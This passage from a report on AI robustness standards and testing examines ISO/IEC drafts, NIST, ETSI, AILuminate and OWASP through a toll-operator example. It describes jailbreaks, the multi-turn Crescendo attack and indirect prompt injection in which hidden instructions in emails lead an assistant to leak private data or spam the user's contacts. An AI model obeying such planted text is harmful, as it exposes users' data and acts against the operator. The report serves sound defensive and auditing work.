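Suppliers can't yet claim conformity with Part 8 or the ISO/IEC red-teaming document, because both are still being developed. Singapore proposed Part 8, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. Indiplomacy (2026) dates the announcement to 20 April 2026 and describes it as the introduction of a new standard, but ISO/IEC lists Part 8 as a project at stage 20.00, with a working group's draft. The red-teaming project began in April 2025, and DIN's project page still lists it as an approved work item.

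AILuminate, which MLCommons first published in December 2024, already produces grades. The official test uses about 12,000 secret prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy violations, and a group of language models judges the answers. A model is graded "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as a reference system built from openly available models. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, "Good" covers 1% to 3%. The grades make models easy to compare, but a toll operator can't tell from them whether the risk is acceptable for its own customers.

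The basic AILuminate test measures safety, not robustness, because it doesn't compare results before and after a change. In October 2025, MLCommons released an early version of a companion benchmark that adds jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and measures how much the safety score falls. This is the kind of performance drop described in the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3. Neither benchmark would detect that the toll chatbot gives the wrong deadline when a driver makes a typing error.

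### Attacks with no size limit

The Part 3 draft's limit on the size of an attacker's change makes sense for a picture, but an attacker who writes to a chatbot can add whole paragraphs or start a new conversation. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack called Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with harmless-looking questions and approaches the forbidden subject over several turns.

A tester could limit the number of attempts instead. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. A report that a model "resists 99% of attacks" is therefore nearly useless unless it states the number of attempts per target. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.

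In an indirect prompt injection, attackers manipulate a model without prompting it directly, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that it will read. Language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so the model may follow instructions in text that it was only supposed to summarise. Vassilev and colleagues report demonstrations in which such text made a system pass on private data or recommend false information. They also describe how a malicious email could make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

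NIST AI 100-2 gives testers a common vocabulary for these attacks, with an identifier for each, but sets no pass mark. It uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, so it doesn't cover mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as those caused by a driver's clumsy wording. For those, the toll operator would need the Part 3 draft or IEEE 3168, which covers accidental changes to text.

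ETSI goes further and requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but it gives no measure of success. The requirement may be impossible to meet literally, since Vassilev and colleagues reported in March 2025 that current models were still highly vulnerable to direct attacks through prompts. An auditor will probably have to accept reasonable protection instead. ETSI covers conformity assessment in a separate document, TS 104 216.

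The testing duties in EN 304 223 are easier to check. Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and system operators must test again before deployment. Both the company that supplies the chatbot's model and the toll operator would therefore have to run tests. ETSI recommends, but does not require, independent security testers and a new round of testing after a major update. It requires a new threat analysis when someone changes a setting. This matters for chatbots because a one-line change to their standing instructions can alter thousands of answers.

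ETSI also plans a report on generative AI, TR 104 159. According to IDM, the report will focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so it probably won't add a robustness test.

### Is reachability the right property for agents?

An agent based on a language model acts through tools, checks the result of each action and chooses the next one. Suppose the toll operator uses one to handle disputed bills. It reads the driver's email, opens the photograph from the gate, checks the account and pays a refund. It should never, for example, refund more than the toll or email one driver's photograph to another.

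Reachability, which concerns whether an agent can get into a given set of states, fits this problem better than stability does. ISO/IEC explains in the Part 3 draft that tests of stability treat each input as independent, while tests of reachability use a "coherent sequence" of an agent's actions. If the agent opens the wrong account in its third step, everything it reads in the fourth will be about the wrong driver. With *sₜ* for the state after *t* steps, *U* for the set of unsafe states and *T* for the maximum number of steps, the requirement is:

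*sₜ* is not in *U* for any *t* ≤ *T*, whatever emails and tool results the agent receives

An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences, even before counting the different texts it could write, so a tester can't try them all. ISO/IEC warns that tests can miss sequences that end in an unsafe state, especially if the environment is unpredictable, and that the probability of the missed ones is hard to assess. It therefore recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the tester uses enough sequences. A controller that can only open or close a barrier might qualify, but an agent that can write any email does not. Reachability is therefore a suitable property for the toll operator to test, but the draft advises against testing it statistically.

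The operator can still estimate a failure rate by running complete disputes. If 1,000 realistic test cases produce no unsafe outcome, the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At 10,000 disputes a month, that could mean up to about 30 unsafe outcomes. The estimate is also a poor guide to how often fraudsters would succeed, because they write their emails specifically to cause an unsafe outcome.

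Tests of single steps are a poor substitute for tests of complete runs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete only 82% of 20-step tasks without a mistake if the errors were independent. But agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the share of correct outcomes could be higher, and it can only be measured on complete runs.

Reachability also covers only part of robustness. An agent that never pays refunds can't pay one that is too large, but it is useless to drivers with a valid complaint. The tester should therefore also compare how often the agent settles disputes correctly when emails are clear and when they are confused or misspelt.

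Restricting an agent's tools is often a better way to prevent the worst outcomes than testing the model. If the payment program rejects every refund larger than the toll, no email can make the agent pay a larger one through that program, and engineers can check the program with ordinary methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output. ETSI similarly requires that an AI system have only the permissions it needs to function. The photographs are harder to protect because the agent needs permission to send them to the right driver.

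Guidance on agents is still thin. The section on them in NIST AI 100-2 is less than a page long. The planned ISO/IEC document on red teaming covers all types of AI system, and therefore agents, but it is not yet available. We found no published standard that includes a measure of robustness over whole sequences of actions.

The most recent practical guide is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation. It covers agents as well as models and applications, and divides the work into eight phases from planning to repair. In one phase, called persistence, testers check whether an attack has lasting effects. At the toll operator, a tester could hide an instruction in an email on Monday and check whether the agent still follows it when it handles another driver's dispute on Friday.

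## How much does a passed assessment show?

Suppose the toll operator's network has passed its fog test by getting 95.5% of 2,000 synthetically fogged pictures right. The operator can conclude that it will also work in real November fog only if networks that cope with synthetic fog also cope with real fog. The evidence for that is mixed, since some synthetic tests predict performance in real weather well and others hardly at all. A good score against attacks can also simply mean that the attacks were unsuitable.

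### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one classifier drops from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on shifted ones, and another from 90% to 76%. The second still gets more of the shifted pictures right, but only because it was better to begin with. They therefore measured *effective robustness*:

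ρ(*f*) = *acc₂*(*f*) − β(*acc₁*(*f*))

Here *acc₁* is the accuracy on ordinary pictures and *acc₂* the accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from *acc₁*, based on 78 networks trained without special robustness measures. If these networks typically get 78% on shifted pictures when they get 90% on ordinary ones, a network with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures but 76% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of −2 points.

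Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the set of newly collected photographs, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For attacks on individual pixels, the correlation was −0.05. Most methods for making networks more robust brought no gain on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied collections helped in several cases, but the best of these networks only reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another exception was a method of training with altered pictures, which gained 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

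ImageNet-V2 doesn't test any particular weather condition, so this result doesn't show whether robustness to synthetic fog predicts robustness to real fog. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions and point out that individual corruptions may be better predictors.

Gains may not even carry over from one set of synthetic corruptions to another. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on both sets (58.1% and 57.7%). Then they tested networks that had trained on altered pictures:

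| Training method | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on the new set | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| Patch Gaussian (patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points, then 1.1 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points, then 5.3 |

The two methods look equally good on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix keeps most of its gain. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the training images and the test corruptions. A network trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of pictures does better on motion blur, even if its training included no motion blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that it kept the test corruptions out of training, even if it trained the network on very similar ones.

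Training images collected from across the web usually include the standard corruptions already. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and found that scores on ImageNet-C were levelling off. They made six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and the models' scores on these varied far more. The best models broadly matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, which suggests that some of the progress since 2020 is not just familiarity with the test.

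### Real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to the toll operator's. They tested segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, on 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. All the networks had trained on street scenes in ordinary weather.

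| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are, on average, a reliable stand-in for real ones. This is probably too generous, because they compared raw scores. A generally more accurate network tends to score higher on both synthetic and real corruptions, an effect that Taori and colleagues had removed.

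Passing a weak test is only slight evidence that a network is robust. Suppose half of the networks on the market are robust to real fog. If a synthetic test passes 90% of those and 60% of the others, a pass raises the chance that a network is robust from 50% to 60%. A test on real foggy pictures that passes 90% of the robust networks and 10% of the others would raise it to 90%.

Synthetic tests can also pick the wrong product. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, compared systems that work out a vehicle's route from its camera. They made 115 altered versions of one recorded drive, and compared the results with four real drives: one for reference, one in rain, one in winter and one in the evening. Two of the systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, are based on neural networks:

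| Type of alteration | System with the smaller error |
|---|---|
| Simple changes to the whole picture, such as contrast | DPVO in 30 of 43 comparisons |
| Changes that take account of the scene, such as fog that thickens with distance | DROID-SLAM in all 33 |
| Combinations, such as rain with altered contrast | DROID-SLAM in 14 of 15 |

In real rain, DROID-SLAM's error was 16.4 metres smaller than DPVO's, close to the 18-metre difference in the combined test. DROID-SLAM also had the smaller error on the winter drive. In the evening condition, its error was 5.5 metres smaller in the combined test, but DPVO's was 10.9 metres smaller on the real drive. Each condition had only one real drive, and each drive took a different route, so the route may explain part of these results. But a buyer who had relied on the simple changes would probably have chosen DPVO, which did worse in real rain.

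Thomas and colleagues also found that a higher severity setting isn't always harder. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres in the mildest synthetic rain to 87.9 metres in the heaviest. An assessor therefore can't test a system only at the strongest level and assume that it would pass at the milder ones.

Another recent comparison supports the same conclusion. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), several image classifiers ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, although two of the training methods were run only once.

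A realistic look is weak evidence that a test is valid. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected measures of appearance fall within the range of real photographs. The paper states that this doesn't check whether rankings carry over to natural weather. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) report that people preferred their synthetic fog to that of an established method in 93% of 440 judgements. Yet with standard settings, detectors trained on this fog and then on real fog did worse in real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. After Mohamed and Huang raised the learning rate tenfold, the synthetic fog improved results by up to 0.0117 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

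Gains from training on synthetic data sometimes carry over to real conditions. In *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), networks trained on a mixture with 9% synthetic rain, including wet surfaces, became better at segmenting real rainy scenes and lost little performance in clear weather.

The toll operator could check its own fog program by running three suppliers' networks on a few hundred synthetically fogged pictures and a few hundred real foggy ones, then seeing whether the ranking and the size of the drop agree. Three networks would come out in the same order by chance one time in six, so five or six would be better.

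### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Projected gradient descent, the usual attack, follows the network's gradient. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten before the picture reaches the network. Raising a value from 121 to 122 now has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But raising it from 124 to 125 still changes the rounded value from 120 to 130, and the harmful pictures still exist. The measured robustness goes up because this attack can no longer find them, though an attacker who searches in another way may succeed at once.

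Gradients can also become useless when a defence adds randomness, or repeats a calculation so often that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of these and defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The accuracy of several fell to zero. The strongest defence on small colour photographs, which trained the network on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

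Developers may hide gradients without meaning to, so Athalye and colleagues list warning signs. One is that a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, which suggests that the longer search got stuck. Others are that random changes cause errors the attack missed, or that an attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on the size of its changes. An assessor who follows the draft of Part 3 can check the first sign with little extra work, because ISO/IEC name both a single-step and a many-step attack. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these signs don't catch every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

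For years, published robustness scores were usually inflated. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses. AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the developers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

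A standard ensemble is harder to fool than a single attack, but it is still a fixed list. In an *adaptive* evaluation, the tester studies the defence first and designs the attack around it. Recent work in neighbouring fields shows that defences can do much worse under this kind of test. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defences against attackers who reconstruct training pictures from a network. Several had seemed strong under fixed attacks, but simple adaptations recovered substantially more from most of them. For language-model agents, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard which had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts fixed attacks as a baseline, but not as a measure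 of what a resourceful attacker could do.

The Part 3 draft doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, so a pass shows only that the named attacks failed with the stated settings. A buyer who expects real attackers should pay for an adaptive test by people with no stake in the result, and ask how long they spent on it. Even a pass on that test doesn't rule out a successful attack. As Athalye and colleagues point out, the defender has to show that no method works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

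### What a proof about pixels has to do with fog

A sound proof of robustness holds even if the network's gradients are hidden. The objection is that these proofs usually cover only input changes far smaller than any that occur on a road.

Fog shows how tiny. Mohamed and Huang use a standard optical formula, Koschmieder's law, in which a pixel with the clear value *J* becomes:

*I* = *J·t* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−*βd*)

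*A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance to the object and *β* the density of the fog, which is about 3 divided by the visibility. Suppose a lorry is 20 metres from the camera and the visibility is 200 metres, the mildest fog in the toll operator's test. Then *t* is about 0.74. If the fog has a brightness of 200, the value of a dark tyre rises from 40 to about 81, a change of 41 steps. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 covers only two steps. At a visibility of 50 metres, the change is about 112 steps.

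Raising the limit on how far each pixel can change wouldn't help with fog. Fog changes all the pixels together in a regular way, whereas the usual proof lets each one change independently. If every pixel could change by up to 41 steps in either direction, the permitted changes would include some that blend a grey van into a grey road, and no network could reasonably be expected to keep the same label.

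The experimental evidence also gives little reason to expect a side benefit. Taori and colleagues found some effective robustness in networks trained to resist small pixel attacks when the natural change was also small, as it is between neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, these networks did 6.7 points better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But that accuracy was low, and the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 points below a ResNet-50 without the special training. These networks had no proofs of robustness, but developers often use similar training to make networks easier to verify.

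A proof establishes only a narrow claim, but it specifies that claim exactly. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC describe formal methods as showing that performance holds under "locally varying conditions", a phrase that fits sensor noise but describes fog poorly. By the criterion in Part 1 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2021), fog at the toll gate is clearly outside the domain where such a proof holds, and the operator can know this before winter. A statistical test gives no such clear warning when the traffic or the weather no longer matches the sample.

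Some narrow questions are also the right ones to ask, such as whether rounding on a cheaper chip can change a label. For fog, the assessor can vary the density instead of the individual pixels, much as researchers did with the slant of handwritten digits. In the formula above, only *β* depends on the fog's density, so the assessor could try to prove that a lorry keeps its label for every visibility between 50 and 200 metres. Only one number varies instead of 150,528, but the doubts about synthetic fog apply to this proof too.

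### Choosing a test that the network will pass

An organisation that assesses its own product chooses most of the test, and can improve the result without changing the network. Suppose a supplier's network gets 97% right with altered brightness, 96% with altered contrast, 95% after compression, 84% in fog and 78% in snow. The average is 90%, but it rises to 93% if the supplier leaves out snow, and to 96% if it leaves out both fog and snow.

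Published results depend just as much on which corruptions are on the list. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without two of their ten new corruptions, two training methods would lose nearly all of their advantage, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4% for ordinary training. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of image classifiers can also change with the severity of the corruption, and that averaging over all levels hides these changes.

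The IEEE image standard doesn't rule out training on the test corruptions, and doing so can greatly raise a score. When Li and colleagues trained a model on their exact distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. They did this only to show that the pictures were still recognisable, and they ask others not to train on the set.

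The documentation duties in the Part 3 draft limit some of these choices:

| Choice | How it can flatter the network | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | Exclude night or low sun | Define and document the domain | The organisation can adjust the domain during development |
| Division of the data | Combine a weak condition with an easy one | Justify the division so that it doesn't skew the evaluation | How finely to divide |
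| Perturbations | Pick mild or familiar ones | Document the unusual conditions and justify the data | Which conditions, and how severe |
| Threshold | Set it just below a known result | Set it before the assessment and justify it | Its value, and any trial run beforehand |
| Repeated tests | Report only the best | No specific duty | Whether to disclose earlier attempts |

The threshold rule doesn't stop a supplier from choosing a threshold that its network has already met in a trial. An organisation that waits until design and development to set its threshold does so, in the words of ISO/IEC, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If the network gets 88.4% right in that evaluation, the supplier can choose 88%, call it the state of the art and then pass the formal assessment. An auditor should therefore ask when the supplier set the threshold and what results the developers already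 had.

Repeated testing can also make a pass weaker evidence of robustness. With 1,000 pictures in each set, a network that should fail can have about a one in five chance of passing by luck. If the supplier draws a fresh sample up to five times and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The final report could leave out the failed tests and still contain only true statements.

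We found no published case of a company manipulating an assessment under the ISO/IEC series. That is only slightly reassuring, because companies rarely publish these assessments.

A buyer can fix the domain and the threshold in its tender, ask for a list of all tests on the final network, and keep two or three perturbations secret until the day of the test. Mintun and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers hold out a set of corruptions that differ from those available during development.

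### The case for testing anyway

A documented claim is still more useful than an undocumented one. A buyer has no way to disprove a supplier's claim that its network is "robust in all weather". If the supplier reports 95.5% on 2,000 pictures, with a named fog program and a visibility of 50 to 200 metres, the buyer can repeat the test, dispute the result and see that snow wasn't included.

The research on failed tests supports recording assumptions. Athalye and colleagues could refute seven defences because each paper had stated what the attacker knew and how large the changes could be. Taori and colleagues ran 204 networks on the same test sets, so they could compare them. If every developer had used private pictures and an unstated limit on the size of changes, both problems would have been much harder to discover.

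Comparable reports also help a buyer who doubts the absolute figures. If three suppliers test on the same pictures with the same settings, a flaw in the fog program affects all three results. The ranking may still be wrong, as it was for the evening drives, but no supplier can gain an advantage by choosing an easier test.

We found no study that measures whether networks fail less often in use when their makers follow the ISO/IEC series, the IEEE standards or DIN SPEC 92001-2, so we don't know whether following them leads to better products. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series is too new for such evidence, but Part 1 has been available since 2021. Comparing companies that follow a standard with companies that don't would prove little, because careful companies are more likely to follow one. A better study would count failures in use for a company's products before and after it adopted a standard,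 and compare the change with the change over the same period at similar companies that adopted it later.
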